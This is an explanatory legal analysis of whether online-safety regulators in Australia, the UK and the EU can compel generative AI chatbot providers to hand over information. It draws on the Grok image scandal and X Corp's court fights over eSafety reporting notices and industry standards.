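# Using online-safety regulators' compulsory information powers on generative AI in Australia, the United Kingdom and the European Union

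## What are these information powers, and why is it unclear whether they cover chatbots?

A compulsory information power is a regulator's legal power to require answers, documents or data, with a penalty for refusing or answering falsely. Australia's eSafety Commissioner, the UK's communications regulator Ofcom and the European Commission, the EU's executive, hold such powers over online services under online-safety laws written mainly for social media and search engines. AI chatbots have since become everyday products, some inside social networks and others as separate apps. Most of what an outsider would need to judge their safety is in company files, such as the results of tests before release, the error rates of filters and the number of complaints about a given harm. Companies publish some of this voluntarily. It is not fully settled whether a regulator can make them hand over the rest,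 and the answer differs between the three jurisdictions.

### How a demand for information differs from a regulator's other tools

The British provision is the easiest to read. Section 100 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* allows Ofcom to require, by notice, "any information" that it needs for its online safety functions, or for deciding whether to use them. Ofcom can also make the recipient obtain or generate information, so a company cannot safely reply that it never collected the figures. Under section 102 of the Act, this "information notice" must set out what Ofcom wants, why, in what form and by when, and the consequences of not complying. The penalty for not responding is separate from any penalty for unsafe conduct. In September, for example, Ofcom (2026) announced that it had fined the provider of a pornography site £700,000 for having no age checks and a further £30,000 for not answering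 a binding information request.

A removal order, by contrast, acts on particular content. eSafety gave X Corp, which runs the social network X, a removal notice over footage of the stabbing of a bishop in Sydney. They went to the Federal Court in 2024 over what the company had to do with those posts. The court held that geo-blocking (hiding posts from users in one country) was a reasonable step and refused to extend an injunction against the company, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *Powers of Online Safety Act tested in Federal Court case*. A regulator that wins such a case gets material taken down or hidden, but does not learn how much similar material there is or why the company's filters let it through. Draft amendments from the Australian Department of Infrastructure, not yet law, would add take-down notices for "fake nude material", which would also act on content.

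Compulsory demands and voluntary requests are harder to tell apart from outside, because people describe both in the same words. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 about sexualised images made with Grok, X's built-in chatbot, and gave the company a chance to explain. The law firm Simmons & Simmons, in *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* (2026), describes this as Ofcom "demanding an explanation". But Ofcom sent its legally binding requests later, in the week after it opened a formal investigation on 12 January, according to its update on the case (Ofcom, 2026).

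Australian law has both kinds of request in the same scheme. eSafety's *Basic Online Safety Expectations* page lists three ways for the Commissioner to seek information about how far services meet the Expectations, which are safety steps the Australian government expects them to take. She can give one provider a reporting notice or make a reporting determination that binds a whole class of services, and providers that fail to comply with either can face civil penalties. She can also request certain facts, such as the number of active users in Australia, but a provider that ignores such a request risks only a statement from the Commissioner about its failure. By November 2025 eSafety had issued 31 reporting notices (23 for a single report and eight for repeated ones) and seven information requests. Ordinary correspondence is a less formal option. In the Baumgarten case, which appears in eSafety's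 list of its legal proceedings, a judge was inclined to the view that the Commissioner may also make requests with no immediate legal consequences in order to promote online safety.

Published transparency reports are also distinct from these powers, though eSafety confusingly calls its reporting notices "transparency notices". A notice compels a provider to answer the regulator. In a separate step, eSafety publishes a summary of the answers for researchers, journalists and the public. Companies also produce their own transparency reports and have considerable say over what goes in them. X has produced three annual risk reports under EU law, and none of them mentions Grok, according to the legal scholar Vergnolle (2026) in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. Compulsory powers exist largely so that the regulator can choose the subject.

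### The three laws

Australia's Online Safety Act 2021 is the oldest of the three. It sorts online services into categories, and eSafety's powers depend on the category. The Expectations are not enforceable in themselves, but the duty to report on them is. eSafety says they apply to social media, messaging and gaming services "and other apps and websites", and that last phrase matters most for chatbots. The Federal Court of Australia case *X Corp v eSafety Commissioner* (2026) shows how much a service's category can matter. Both sides agreed that X is a "social media service", but eSafety wanted to hold it to an industry standard written for "relevant electronic services", the Act's term for messaging and similar services. They went to court over whether X could be both at once.

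The UK's Online Safety Act 2023, which Ofcom enforces, broadly covers search services, services that publish pornographic content, and user-to-user services. Section 3 defines a user-to-user service as an internet service, such as a social network, on which one user may encounter content that another user has generated, uploaded or shared there.

The EU's Digital Services Act puts its strictest duties on very large online platforms and search engines, which are services that have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated. The Commission supervises these services directly. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, a list of society-wide harms that includes the spread of illegal content, and the Commission can request information from them by simple request or by binding decision. A case from this month is typical of what the law's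 drafters had in mind, because third parties made the harmful material and the platform showed it to millions of users. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission takes the preliminary view that Meta did not properly assess or reduce the risk of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. If the Commission confirms that view, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

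### Services that carry material and services that make it

These laws address situations in which one person posts something, another comes across it, and the company in the middle can look for it, limit its spread or take it down. With a chatbot, the company's own system produces the text or image when a user asks for it, and quite possibly nobody else will ever see it. The company therefore has no uploader to ban and often no post to remove.

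In Britain, Ofcom explained in a February 2026 update that the Act does not regulate a chatbot if users can interact only with the chatbot and not with each other, it does not search multiple websites or databases for its answers, and it cannot generate pornographic content. Even when the Act does regulate a chatbot, much of its output may fall outside the Act. An image the chatbot creates without searching the internet is generally covered only if it is pornographic or users can share it with other users of the chatbot. One odd result, on Ofcom's reading, is that the Act's safety duties can apply to a passage encouraging self-harm when a chatbot finds it on the web, but not when the chatbot writes much the same passage itself in a private conversation.

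These laws can apply to chatbots. In the UK, a chatbot whose users can share its output with one another is a user-to-user service, whether it is the whole product or part of a bigger one, according to an Ofcom letter that Simmons & Simmons quote. In Australia, the Expectations list generative AI among the features that providers should make safe to use, and eSafety has already given notices to four companies that offer AI companions (chatbots that play a friend or partner): Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub.AI. In the EU, how the law treats a product like ChatGPT depends on whether it fits one of the existing categories. There is some doubt in all three places, but the amount varies, and it concerns different wording in each statute.

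### Integrated and standalone, provider and developer

Much of the confusion comes from mixing up two questions, how people reach the chatbot and which company is answerable for it. An integrated chatbot is an assistant inside another service, and the law may cover it through that service. A standalone chatbot is its own website or app and has to fit a legal category by itself. The provider is the company that the law treats as operating the service, and regulators normally address notices to it. The model developer is the company that trained the AI model, and may or may not also be the provider.

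Grok shows why both matter. Even specialists confuse the companies involved. *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* (2026), by the law firm RPC, describes Grok as a chatbot developed by X. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* more accurately explains that the AI company xAI created Grok as a general-purpose assistant and that X embedded a version of the model in its platform. On X, Grok is both a feature and an account that answers users in public. It is also a separate product with its own subscriptions. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing for its stock-market listing, also describes an interface through which outside developers can build Grok models into their own software. The provider of the resulting app could then be a firm that had no part in training the model.

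SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, now owns all of this. According to the same filing, xAI acquired X's parent company with effect from 28 March 2025, and SpaceX acquired xAI with effect from 2 February 2026. The xAI business took the name SpaceXAI in July, as Moon (2026) reported in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, but the regulators' documents from earlier in the year use the old name. SpaceX reports Grok and X together in a single "AI segment".

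Common ownership does not make the two companies one provider, however. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) is named after the company that provides X, while Ofcom treats xAI as the provider of standalone Grok. If Ofcom wants the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system produce harmful output) on the image model behind Grok, the company responsible for X may not have them, but its sister company, which trained the model, may.

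### The Grok images

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of X gave Grok photographs of real people and had it alter them with a few words of instruction. They used it to undress women and children and to put children in sexualised poses, in some cases showing them being physically hurt. Because the tool was part of a social network, the pictures spread on X in very large numbers rather than staying in private chats. Vergnolle, citing the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. On 14 January X announced that the Grok account would no longer edit images of real people in revealing clothing, and that it would block users from generating such images in places where they are illegal. According to RPC, X later limited the account's image tools to paying subscribers.

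By then authorities in several countries had acted. Ofcom opened its investigation on 12 January and the European Commission followed on 26 January. India's government sent X a formal notice, French prosecutors began a criminal investigation, and Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok. In April SpaceX warned prospective investors that it could lose access to some markets because of such inquiries, and said this had happened before, according to The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery* (2026).

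The regulators' cases followed the distinction between integrated and standalone chatbots quite closely. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) focuses on the risks that X took on by deploying Grok's functions in its platform. Vergnolle goes a little further and argues that Grok is either part of X's own service or a system related to it, so X should have assessed it all along. The Commission has yet to decide this point. In Britain, Ofcom could investigate how the images spread on X, but said that it was "currently unable to investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service", even though the same model could produce the same images in either place.

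### Three tests for an information power

A regulator can use one of these powers to learn something useful about a chatbot only if the law covers the service and allows the question, and the regulator can get an answer in practice.

The Grok affair drew attention to coverage, the test that standalone chatbots are most likely to fail. But a service that the law doesn't cover for one purpose can still be covered for another. In the same update in which Ofcom explained what it could not investigate, it said it continued "to demand answers from xAI" about the risks of standalone Grok and was considering an investigation into age checks for pornography.

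The regulator's question must also be on a permitted subject. An Australian reporting notice has to concern the Expectations. Ofcom must need the information for its online safety functions and must give its reason in the notice. If a chatbot falls under the UK Act only because it can produce pornography, Ofcom could easily justify asking about age checks, but it would need a different justification to ask how the chatbot responds to a suicidal teenager.

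The last test is whether the regulator can get the information in practice. The provider may be abroad, the developer may hold the relevant records, or the company may send a response that does not answer the regulator's questions. In the Federal Court of Australia's *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp (Civil Penalty)* (2026), X Corp admitted that it had failed to report in the manner and form that an Australian notice required. Nobody disputed that Twitter, the original recipient, ran a social media service, the kind of business Parliament had written the law for. eSafety started the case in 2023, and the court gave judgment in May 2026.

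## Which chatbots does Australia's Online Safety Act cover?

The Act covers almost every chatbot that people in Australia can use, because its residual category includes nearly any online service that gives users access to material. It is harder to determine which of the Act's three categories a particular chatbot belongs to. The category matters little for reporting notices, which eSafety can give to a provider in any of the three, but it greatly affects which industry rules the provider must follow. X Corp won a court case on that point in August 2026.

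### The three categories

The definitions are in sections 13, 13A and 14 of the Act, which the Federal Court of Australia quoted in its judgment.

Section 13 sets three conditions for a social media service. Its sole or primary purpose must be to let two or more users interact socially online, users must be able to link to or interact with one another, and they must be able to post material. Social interaction includes sharing material for social purposes but excludes business dealings. Advertising does not count as a purpose, so a social network cannot avoid the definition by arguing that it exists to sell advertisements.

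Section 13A covers relevant electronic services, which let users communicate with each other by email, text message, instant messaging or chat, or play online games together. The definition does not depend on the service's main purpose.

Section 14 defines the residual category, the designated internet service. It covers any service that lets users access material over the internet, or delivers material to them that way, unless it is a social media service, a relevant electronic service or an on-demand program service. Unlike a user-to-user service in UK law, a designated internet service needs only one user, such as a person reading a chatbot's answers.

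The government can add services to the first two categories through legislative rules, and the Minister can remove services from the third. A service is exempt from all three if none of its material reaches anyone in Australia. None of the tests depends on where the provider is based.

### Four chatbots

Section 14 excludes anything that falls under section 13 or 13A, so the simplest method is to try those two first.

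ChatGPT, the easiest case, is a designated internet service because it gives people access to material and does not meet the definitions in section 13 or 13A. An ordinary conversation has no second user, so ChatGPT lacks the social purpose that section 13 requires. Section 13A requires users to communicate with other users, and the model is not a user. eSafety's *Basic Online Safety Expectations Regulatory Guidance* (2025) supports this reading, listing "some services which deploy or distribute generative AI models" as designated internet services unless they fit another category.

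By the same reasoning, standalone Grok is a designated internet service. eSafety is investigating xAI under the industry standard for those services, according to its *Unlawful Material Codes and Standards* (2026), a briefing for parliamentary hearings. In eSafety's *Formal warning* (2025), the Commissioner also found that two "nudify" sites, which turn photographs of clothed people into fake nudes, were designated internet services. Both sites belonged to one unnamed provider, and the Commissioner found that they were also "high impact generative AI" services, a subgroup with extra duties. eSafety's *Notice directing compliance with Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code* (2026) again relies on section 14, this time against an AI service provider without the required age checks.

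Grok inside X is harder to classify. Everyone accepts that X is a social media service, so the question is whether Grok is part of X or a separate service that people reach through it. If it is part of X, section 13 covers it and section 14 does not. eSafety's practice suggests that Grok is part of X. In January 2026, eSafety said that its earlier reporting notices to X about child sexual exploitation had included questions on generative AI features such as Grok.

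The fourth case is a companion app on which users design characters and publish them for other people to talk to. Users are posting material, and if they can follow each other or comment, they are also interacting. But most people presumably open such an app to talk to the characters, not each other. If so, its main purpose is not interaction between users, and it is not a social media service. It may be a relevant electronic service if it also has private messages between users. Otherwise, it is probably a designated internet service. Two similar apps could therefore fall into different categories because only one lets users message each other.

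### X Corp's challenge to a second standard

The August case was about the mandatory rules for the worst material, such as child sexual exploitation and pro-terror material. Industry associations draft codes, which eSafety registers. If eSafety considers a draft inadequate, it can write its own standard. According to eSafety, a provider that breaches a standard can face civil penalty proceedings directly, while a provider that breaches a code is first directed to comply and faces penalties only if it disobeys.

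eSafety registered a code for social media services in June 2023, and X Corp had taken part in developing it. The regulator did not register the industry's draft for relevant electronic services and wrote a standard instead. Its first version, from November 2023, would have left each service under whichever code or standard best matched its "predominant functionality". The final version, of June 2024, dropped that test and applied "to the exclusion of any industry code". An internal eSafety email gave the reason, which was to stop "forum shopping" between the standard and the social media code. eSafety then told companies that a social network with messaging or chat would probably be a relevant electronic service as well, and would have to follow the standard in place of the code.

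X Corp sued in May 2025, asking the Federal Court of Australia to declare that the standard did not apply to X or, failing that, was invalid. The Commissioner replied that nothing in the Act makes the categories mutually exclusive, so X could be both a social media service and a relevant electronic service. She added that a provider could belong to two sections of the industry and take part in consultations for both. She also argued that Parliament had meant the Act to cope with new technology, and that X Corp's reading would let companies choose the rules they preferred.

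Justice Raper agreed that no provision expressly makes the categories exclusive, but found that the Act's text and structure do. She relied heavily on the words "sole or primary purpose" in section 13. Parliament knew that social networks let people message each other, since the explanatory memorandum to the bill mentioned messaging on Facebook and Instagram. If a messaging function were enough to make a social network a relevant electronic service too, the categories would overlap enormously and section 13 would have little effect. On her reading, the main-purpose test exists to decide which category such a service belongs to. She saw the exclusions in section 14 as further evidence that each service has one category. Companies cannot choose which rules apply to them, because a service's category is determined objectively.

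Paragraphs 33 to 40 of the judgment are the most relevant to information powers, because they cover Part 4 of the Act, which contains the Expectations and reporting notices. Section 45 gives the Minister separate powers to set expectations for each of the three kinds of service, so a service that was two kinds at once might face two contradictory sets. The Commissioner conceded that this was possible in theory but called it an extreme example, and said the provider could explain the contradiction in its report. The judge was not persuaded. She asked which set the provider was supposed to follow, and pointed out that the provider would still fail to meet one of them and risk a public statement from eSafety. She also noted that section 49, on periodic reporting notices, lists the three kinds of service separately, and that section 55, on publicising a failure to comply, joins them with "or".

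She used Part 4 as evidence of what the definitions mean. No reporting notice was in dispute, and those paragraphs do not narrow the range of providers that can receive one.

The court declared that the standard does not apply to X Corp "in relation to its provision of X". It did not rule on whether the standard was invalid, so the standard still binds messaging and gaming services. The judge also noted that the regulator can write a standard for social media if the existing code proves deficient, and that legislative rules can redefine the categories. eSafety told Information Age that it would consider its next steps, and in August it was unclear whether it would appeal. No report of an appeal seems to have appeared since, but one may have been filed.

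### Does a chatbot take the category of its host?

The judgment does not mention Grok or any other chatbot. But if every service has exactly one category, then presumably an integrated chatbot takes the category of its host and the standalone version is a designated internet service. The same model would then be subject to an industry code in one place and a standard in the other.

The newest industry codes cover age-restricted material such as pornography, and their drafters seem to have thought of an integrated chatbot as a feature of its host. eSafety explains that the codes for social media and messaging services include duties for services with integrated generative AI that can produce high-impact material. Providers of high-impact AI services in the residual category have their own code and standard.

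I think the inference is weakest on what counts as one service.

X Corp and the Commissioner treated the platform as a single thing, so the judge did not have to decide what counts as part of X. Because Grok is also sold separately, a lawyer could argue that X merely gives people access to another service, which xAI provides. The declaration covers only X Corp's provision of X, so a second service could still fall into a different category. The argument looks weak for the Grok account's public replies, which are posts on X like any others, but stronger for conversations with Grok that other X users cannot see.

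If ChatGPT or a companion app lets its users message each other, section 13A, read literally, could make the whole product a relevant electronic service, and section 14 would then exclude it from the residual category. A court might instead decide that a chatbot with a messaging function is not "a chat service". The August ruling is not much help, because it relied on the main-purpose test in section 13, and section 13A has no such test.

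How the Act classifies chatbots that search the web is also unsettled. For codes and standards, the Act treats internet search engines as a separate section of the industry, but section 14 does not exclude them from designated internet services. Such a chatbot might plausibly belong to either group, and the judge had no reason to consider how the two relate.

In late November 2026 Parliament passed a Digital Duty of Care. Technology companies that fail to prevent foreseeable harm could face multibillion-dollar fines, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026). Telecompaper's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care legislation for online platforms* reports that the new duties explicitly cover AI chatbot providers. The Federal Court interpreted the Act as it stood before this legislation, so any change to the three definitions would override an inference from its ruling.

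Most of these doubts are tolerable for reporting notices. Addressing a notice to the wrong company would be a more serious mistake than misjudging the category. Even so, eSafety has good reason to get both the company and the category right, because X Corp has challenged an earlier notice, arguing that it did not meet the Act's requirements.

### What the Expectations say about generative AI

The Minister first set the Expectations in January 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and amended them on 30 May 2024. The amendment added section 8A, which applies if a service "uses or enables the use of" generative AI capabilities. That wording fits both standalone chatbots and those built into other services.

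Section 8A contains two expectations. The provider should take reasonable steps to consider users' safety, and to build in safety measures, when it designs, implements and maintains the AI. It should also take reasonable steps to minimise, proactively, the extent to which people can use the AI to produce unlawful or harmful material or to facilitate such activity. The section then gives examples of reasonable steps:

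- assessing and reducing risks at every stage, from design to after release
- explaining the AI and its risks to users
- keeping unlawful and harmful material out of training data, as far as reasonably practicable
- detecting and blocking prompts that would generate such material, again as far as reasonably practicable

eSafety gives further examples in its guidance, including red-teaming and stress-testing, warnings that an answer may be wrong or harmful, ways for users to report bad output and follow up on their reports, and watermarks that identify AI-generated material. Providers could also publish system cards, which set out a model's capabilities, limits and intended uses. Most of this advice is probably older than the December 2025 edition, because eSafety attributes the 2024 revision to the amendment and the December 2025 one to the registration of the age-restricted material codes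 in its version history. The newer material on AI is mainly about how section 8A relates to those codes. eSafety says section 8A is wider, because it applies to any social media, relevant electronic or designated internet service with a generative AI capability, and to unlawful and harmful material generally.

Providers can choose other steps. Section 8A allows a reporting notice to cover testing, training data and prompt filters.

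Chatbot providers that did not develop the underlying model may be able to give eSafety only limited answers. eSafety accepts that reasonable steps depend on a service's role in developing and deploying the AI, and on what it controls. A small companion app that rents a model from another company can describe its own filters, but may have had no control over the training data. The Act may also cover companies further up the supply chain, since eSafety's description of the residual category includes services that distribute models. Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, changed its terms after discussions with eSafety. Account holders must now take steps to minimise the risk that their models will generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material, according to the eSafety briefing.

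### The separate investigations of X and xAI

eSafety was already investigating X when the Grok images appeared. Emails in eSafety's *LOG 179 Document Set* (2026), a release under freedom of information law, show that it opened the case in October 2025 over child sexual exploitation material on the platform. On 8 January 2026 it wrote to X that it had not found such material "as readily accessible on any other mainstream service", and asked for a response by 16 January. It also wrote to the company that week about Grok.

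Later that month, eSafety began a second investigation, into the Grok AI service. According to the eSafety briefing, the provider was X Corp in the first case and X.AI LLC in the second, and the regulator sought information from both. In The Nightly's *Australia’s internet regulator launches second probe into X*, the Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, said the first investigation was about X hosting child sexual abuse material and the second was about the standard for designated internet services. eSafety therefore investigated the platform that spread the images separately from the service that could make them. Unlike Ofcom, it had rules it could apply to the use of standalone Grok to make illegal images.

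The standard is also limited in protecting adults, who appeared in many of the Grok images. The briefing acknowledges that the codes and standards for unlawful material cannot deal with systemic image-based abuse of adults. eSafety can seek the removal of particular images, and the age-restricted material codes can keep children from seeing explicit ones, but neither stops a service from generating them. The Expectations are broader and mention non-consensual intimate images. eSafety could therefore use a reporting notice to ask xAI how it prevents fake nudes of adults, even though this investigation could not lead to a penalty for generating them.

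The August ruling has probably weakened the older case. In the emails, eSafety wrote that it was investigating X under an "applicable industry standard" and that X was arguing in court that an industry code should apply instead. eSafety did not name the standard, but the description matches the one that X Corp successfully challenged. eSafety can still pursue X under the social media code, but it would have to direct the company to comply before seeking a penalty.

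The ruling does not directly affect the xAI investigation, which has a different legal basis. However, xAI could use the one-category reasoning to argue that images made inside X fall under the social media code, and that the standard covers only what people made with standalone Grok.

Neither investigation appears to have produced a public result. The entries in eSafety's *Enforcement actions and outcomes* run to 6 November 2026, and none names X, xAI or Grok. Several entries withhold the provider's name on public safety grounds, so an unnamed entry could still relate to one of the investigations. But eSafety withheld the names of the nudify sites to avoid drawing potential offenders to them, and that reason probably wouldn't apply to Grok.

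## What can an Australian notice demand, and what happened when X resisted one?

An Australian reporting notice requires a provider to report on how far it met the Basic Online Safety Expectations during a set period, and eSafety can require the report to take the form of answers to its questions. X Corp has contested two such notices. In the first case, it argued that a notice addressed to Twitter, Inc. did not bind it after a merger. It lost, and in May 2026 the Federal Court ordered it to pay A$650,000 for answering about five weeks late. The second case ended with a ruling that eSafety may ask questions but must tie them to the Expectations.

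### Periodic and one-off notices

The *Online Safety Act 2021* provides for two kinds of reporting notice. A periodic notice (section 49) requires reports at regular intervals, and a one-off notice (section 56) requires a single report. The Commissioner can give either kind to a provider in any of the Act's three categories, as long as the Minister has set Expectations for the service. The notice can cover some or all of those Expectations. A company that only developed the model inside someone else's chatbot is presumably not the chatbot's provider, so the Commissioner could not give it a notice about that chatbot.

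Before giving a notice, the Commissioner must consider how many complaints eSafety received in the past 12 months about material on the service, whether the provider has broken the reporting rules before, and whether its safety practices or terms of use are deficient. She must also consider whether the provider has agreed to report regularly to the government department, and anything else she thinks relevant. None of these is a precondition, so a chatbot provider can receive a notice even if nobody has complained. This is useful because people who get a harmful answer in a private conversation may never tell eSafety. eSafety says it may also consider how many people use a service, whether children do, and how little the provider has published about its safety measures.

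A report must cover six to 24 months. The provider has at least 28 days to submit it, counted from the date of a one-off notice or, under a periodic notice, from the end of each interval. Notices are therefore slow in an emergency. When eSafety wrote to X on 8 January 2026, it asked for a response in eight days. A report under a one-off notice given that day could not have been due before 5 February.

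The provider must also prepare the report "in the manner and form specified in the notice". In practice, eSafety sends a template of questions. The provider must answer yes or no where a question calls for it, and must list all the relevant tools where a question asks for them. A provider that is asked for a number and instead describes its commitment to safety has not complied, even if the description is true.

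Sections 50 and 57 require a provider to comply only "to the extent" that it is capable of doing so. eSafety's guidance treats this limit mainly as a matter of missing data. A provider that does not collect a figure and cannot obtain it should offer relevant alternative data, after checking with eSafety that this is acceptable. Suppose a chatbot provider has never measured how often its classifier misses sexualised images of children. The provider could say that it is incapable of stating the rate, and eSafety could reply that the provider can work it out from its logs. It is unclear which argument would succeed. The UK rule is stricter on paper, since Ofcom can make a company generate information.

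The same time limits and penalties apply to a reporting determination under section 52 or 59, which could cover, for example, all AI companion apps. But the Act does not require the Commissioner to take the listed considerations into account before making one.

### The notice to Twitter

On 22 February 2023 the Commissioner gave Twitter, Inc. a one-off notice about child sexual exploitation and abuse. It covered 24 January 2022 to 31 January 2023 and contained 31 questions. Most called for a yes, a no or a number, followed by an explanation. The deadline was 29 March.

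Twitter, Inc. merged into X Corp on 15 March, two weeks before the report was due. X Corp sent a report on the day of the deadline, but it left some questions blank and answered others incompletely. eSafety wrote to X Corp about the gaps on 6 April, and X Corp sent further answers on 5 May. Both sides later agreed that the breach ended on that date. eSafety had its answers within three months of asking, and the litigation over the next three years was about whether X Corp was liable for the delay.

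In October 2023 eSafety gave X Corp an infringement notice, a fine that the recipient can pay or contest. The fine was A$610,500, according to the technology news site TahawulTech. X Corp challenged the notice in the Federal Court in November, according to MLex's *Data Privacy & Security*. It also challenged eSafety's formal statement that the company had failed to comply. In December eSafety started its own case for a civil penalty, which the court put on hold until it had decided X Corp's challenge.

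X Corp argued that it was not obliged to respond on behalf of Twitter, Inc., the company to which eSafety had given the notice, as AdNews' *Federal Court says X was obliged to respond to eSafety transparency notice* (2024) explains. Justice Michael Wheelahan of the Federal Court rejected this argument in October 2024 ([2024] FCA 1159). He looked to the law of Nevada, where X Corp is registered, and decided that the "liabilities" it took over from Twitter included regulatory obligations such as the duty to answer a notice, according to InnovationAus' *eSafety takes win against X as legal battle continues*. X Corp appealed to the Full Court, a larger bench of the same court, which rejected every ground of the appeal in 2025 and ordered the company to pay eSafety's costs ([2025] FCAFC 99), as eSafety's *Full Federal Court rejects X Corp. appeal* reports.

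AI companies are also bought and restructured, so the question could arise again. When a buyer acquires a provider's shares, the provider usually remains the same legal person, so a notice would still bind it. After this case, a company that absorbs another under Nevada law also takes on its unanswered notices. The position is less certain if a company sells a chatbot without merging with the buyer, or merges under a law that treats liabilities differently, because the first ruling relied on Nevada law.

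### The consent judgment

After its merger argument failed, X Corp admitted the breach and agreed a penalty with eSafety. A judge must be satisfied that an agreed penalty is appropriate, and Justice Wheelahan approved this one on 21 May 2026 ([2026] FCA 629).

X Corp admitted that it had not answered items 14(b), 14(e), 19(a), 26 and 26(a), although it could have. It had also answered these items less fully than it could have: 1(b), 1(c), 3(b), 4(b), 6(c), 7(a) to (f), 10, 16(a), 17(b), 22(a) to (i), 25 and 27. The failures affected 14 of the 31 questions. The public cannot read X Corp's responses because the court made them confidential.

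The penalty of A$650,000 was close to the agreed maximum of A$687,500. The judge accepted that some circumstances justified a small reduction. The breach had been fairly short, and this was the first one-off notice that Twitter had received under the Act. Responding had also taken the company significant time and resources, because the information was sensitive and because of the way the company stored its data. But the judge thought that a company of X Corp's size should pay nearly the maximum, or the penalty would just be a business expense.

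X Corp also agreed to contribute A$100,000 to eSafety's costs in the three related cases. Resisting the notice therefore delayed payment by about two and a half years and cost X Corp A$139,500 more than the original fine, plus its own legal fees, which is not much of a deterrent for a company that large.

The settlement also meant that the Federal Court of Australia never had to interpret the word "capable". The court noted that this qualification could have led to extensive argument about X Corp's compliance. X Corp's admission avoided that argument, so there is still no ruling in this litigation on how thoroughly a provider must search its records, or whether it must calculate figures it does not already have.

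### May eSafety ask questions?

In March 2024 eSafety gave notices about terrorist and violent extremist material to Google, Meta, Reddit, Telegram, WhatsApp and X. According to Henning and Buckley's *X looks to clarify power of eSafety, online safety laws in Federal Court*, none of the six had chosen to give the information through a voluntary scheme run by the OECD. X Corp challenged its notice before the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions. The Administrative Review Tribunal has since replaced it.

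The main issue was what "manner and form" allows. Section 56 refers to a report on compliance with the Expectations but does not mention questions. On a narrow reading, eSafety could choose the subject and layout of the report, but could not set the provider a questionnaire. The case also concerned whether eSafety could frame questions around a narrower topic, here terrorism and violent extremism.

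In matter 2024/2579, the Tribunal found that the Commissioner does have the power to ask questions, and that she must frame them by reference to the Expectations, according to eSafety's list of its legal proceedings. That summary is a single sentence without reasons, so it is hard to tell how close the connection has to be. Two invented questions for the provider of an image-generating chatbot give some idea of what the ruling probably permits and excludes:

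- What steps did you take in the first half of 2026 to keep child sexual abuse material out of your model's training data, and how much did you find?
- Which datasets did you use to train your model?

eSafety could almost certainly ask the first one. Section 8A of the Expectations gives keeping unlawful and harmful material out of training data as an example of a reasonable step, and the question asks what the provider did during a permitted period. The second covers some of the same ground but has no stated connection to any Expectation. eSafety could probably rescue it by asking which datasets the provider checked for such material.

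So where the Expectations cover a topic, the ruling mostly affects how eSafety words its questions. Rewording would not help with a question about how much computing power a company used for training, or when it plans to release its next model. eSafety also needs to choose dates carefully, because if the company had finished assembling its training data by the end of 2025, it could truthfully answer the first question with "none".

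eSafety can presumably ask about particular harms, such as terrorism or suicide, in the same way. Its guidance says that it is likely to use targeted questions of this kind because some of the Expectations are so broad. The advocacy group Reset.Tech Australia is less satisfied with the arrangement. Reset.Tech Australia's *OSA Review Submission* complains that eSafety can request only information relevant to the Expectations, which also limits what the public learns from eSafety's summaries. The generative AI section makes this less of a problem for chatbots than it would have been before May 2024.

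### How the penalty figures fit together

Australian penalties are usually given as up to A$825,000 a day for ignoring a notice and A$49.5 million or more for breaching an industry code or standard. The way the Act sets penalties explains why these figures differ from the A$650,000 that X Corp had to pay. The Act uses penalty units, whose dollar value rises over time, and a company can face five times as many units as an individual. Failing to comply with a notice carries 500 units, or 2,500 for a company.

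| Maximum for a company | What it is for | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| A$687,500 | X Corp's failure to comply in 2023 | 2,500 units at A$275 |
| A$825,000 | Failing to comply with a notice, as usually quoted | 2,500 units at A$330 |
| A$910,000 | The same failure, at the apparent current value | 2,500 units at A$364 |
| A$49.5 million | Breaching a code or standard, as usually quoted | 150,000 units at A$330 |
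| A$54.6 million | The same breach, at the apparent current value | 150,000 units at A$364 |

The value of A$364 per penalty unit is an inference from the new duty of care legislation. Telecompaper's *Australia introduces Digital Duty of Care bill for online platforms* gives the bill's maximum penalty as A$109.2 million, and an earlier draft set the main penalty at 60,000 units, or 300,000 for a company. Dividing A$109.2 million by 300,000 gives A$364. If the bill kept that number of units, the commonly quoted figures are already slightly too low.

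The words "a day" make a much bigger difference. They presumably come from section 93 of the Regulatory Powers (Standard Provisions) Act 2014, on continuing contraventions, which can make each day of delay a separate breach. eSafety seems to have counted days when it fined X Corp A$610,500 in 2023. At A$275 a unit, that is 2,220 units, or exactly 60 for each of the 37 days between the deadline and the company's further answers. If the court had applied the full maximum to each of those days, X Corp could have faced more than A$25 million. Instead, the judge accepted the two sides' agreement on the maximum for a single contravention. Because they had settled, this does not rule out a daily calculation in a later case, but a court would not necessarily order A$825,000 for each day of delay.

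The penalty for breaching a code or standard is 60 times as large as the penalty for failing to comply with a reporting notice. eSafety says it may use a provider's answers to a notice when it assesses whether the provider has complied with a code or standard, so an honest answer could help expose the company to the larger penalty. A company with something to hide might prefer to risk the smaller penalty rather than answer honestly.

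### Other ways to get information

eSafety can also make a request under section 20 of the Expectations. Besides the number of active users, it can ask about complaints that users have broken the terms of use, the time a provider took to comply with removal notices, its safety measures, and how well the measures it has announced are working. This last subject suits chatbots well. When X announced in January 2026 that Grok would stop editing images of real people in revealing clothing, eSafety could have asked for a report on whether the restriction worked. The provider has 30 days to respond. If it refuses, eSafety can ask again through a reporting notice, which does carry a penalty.

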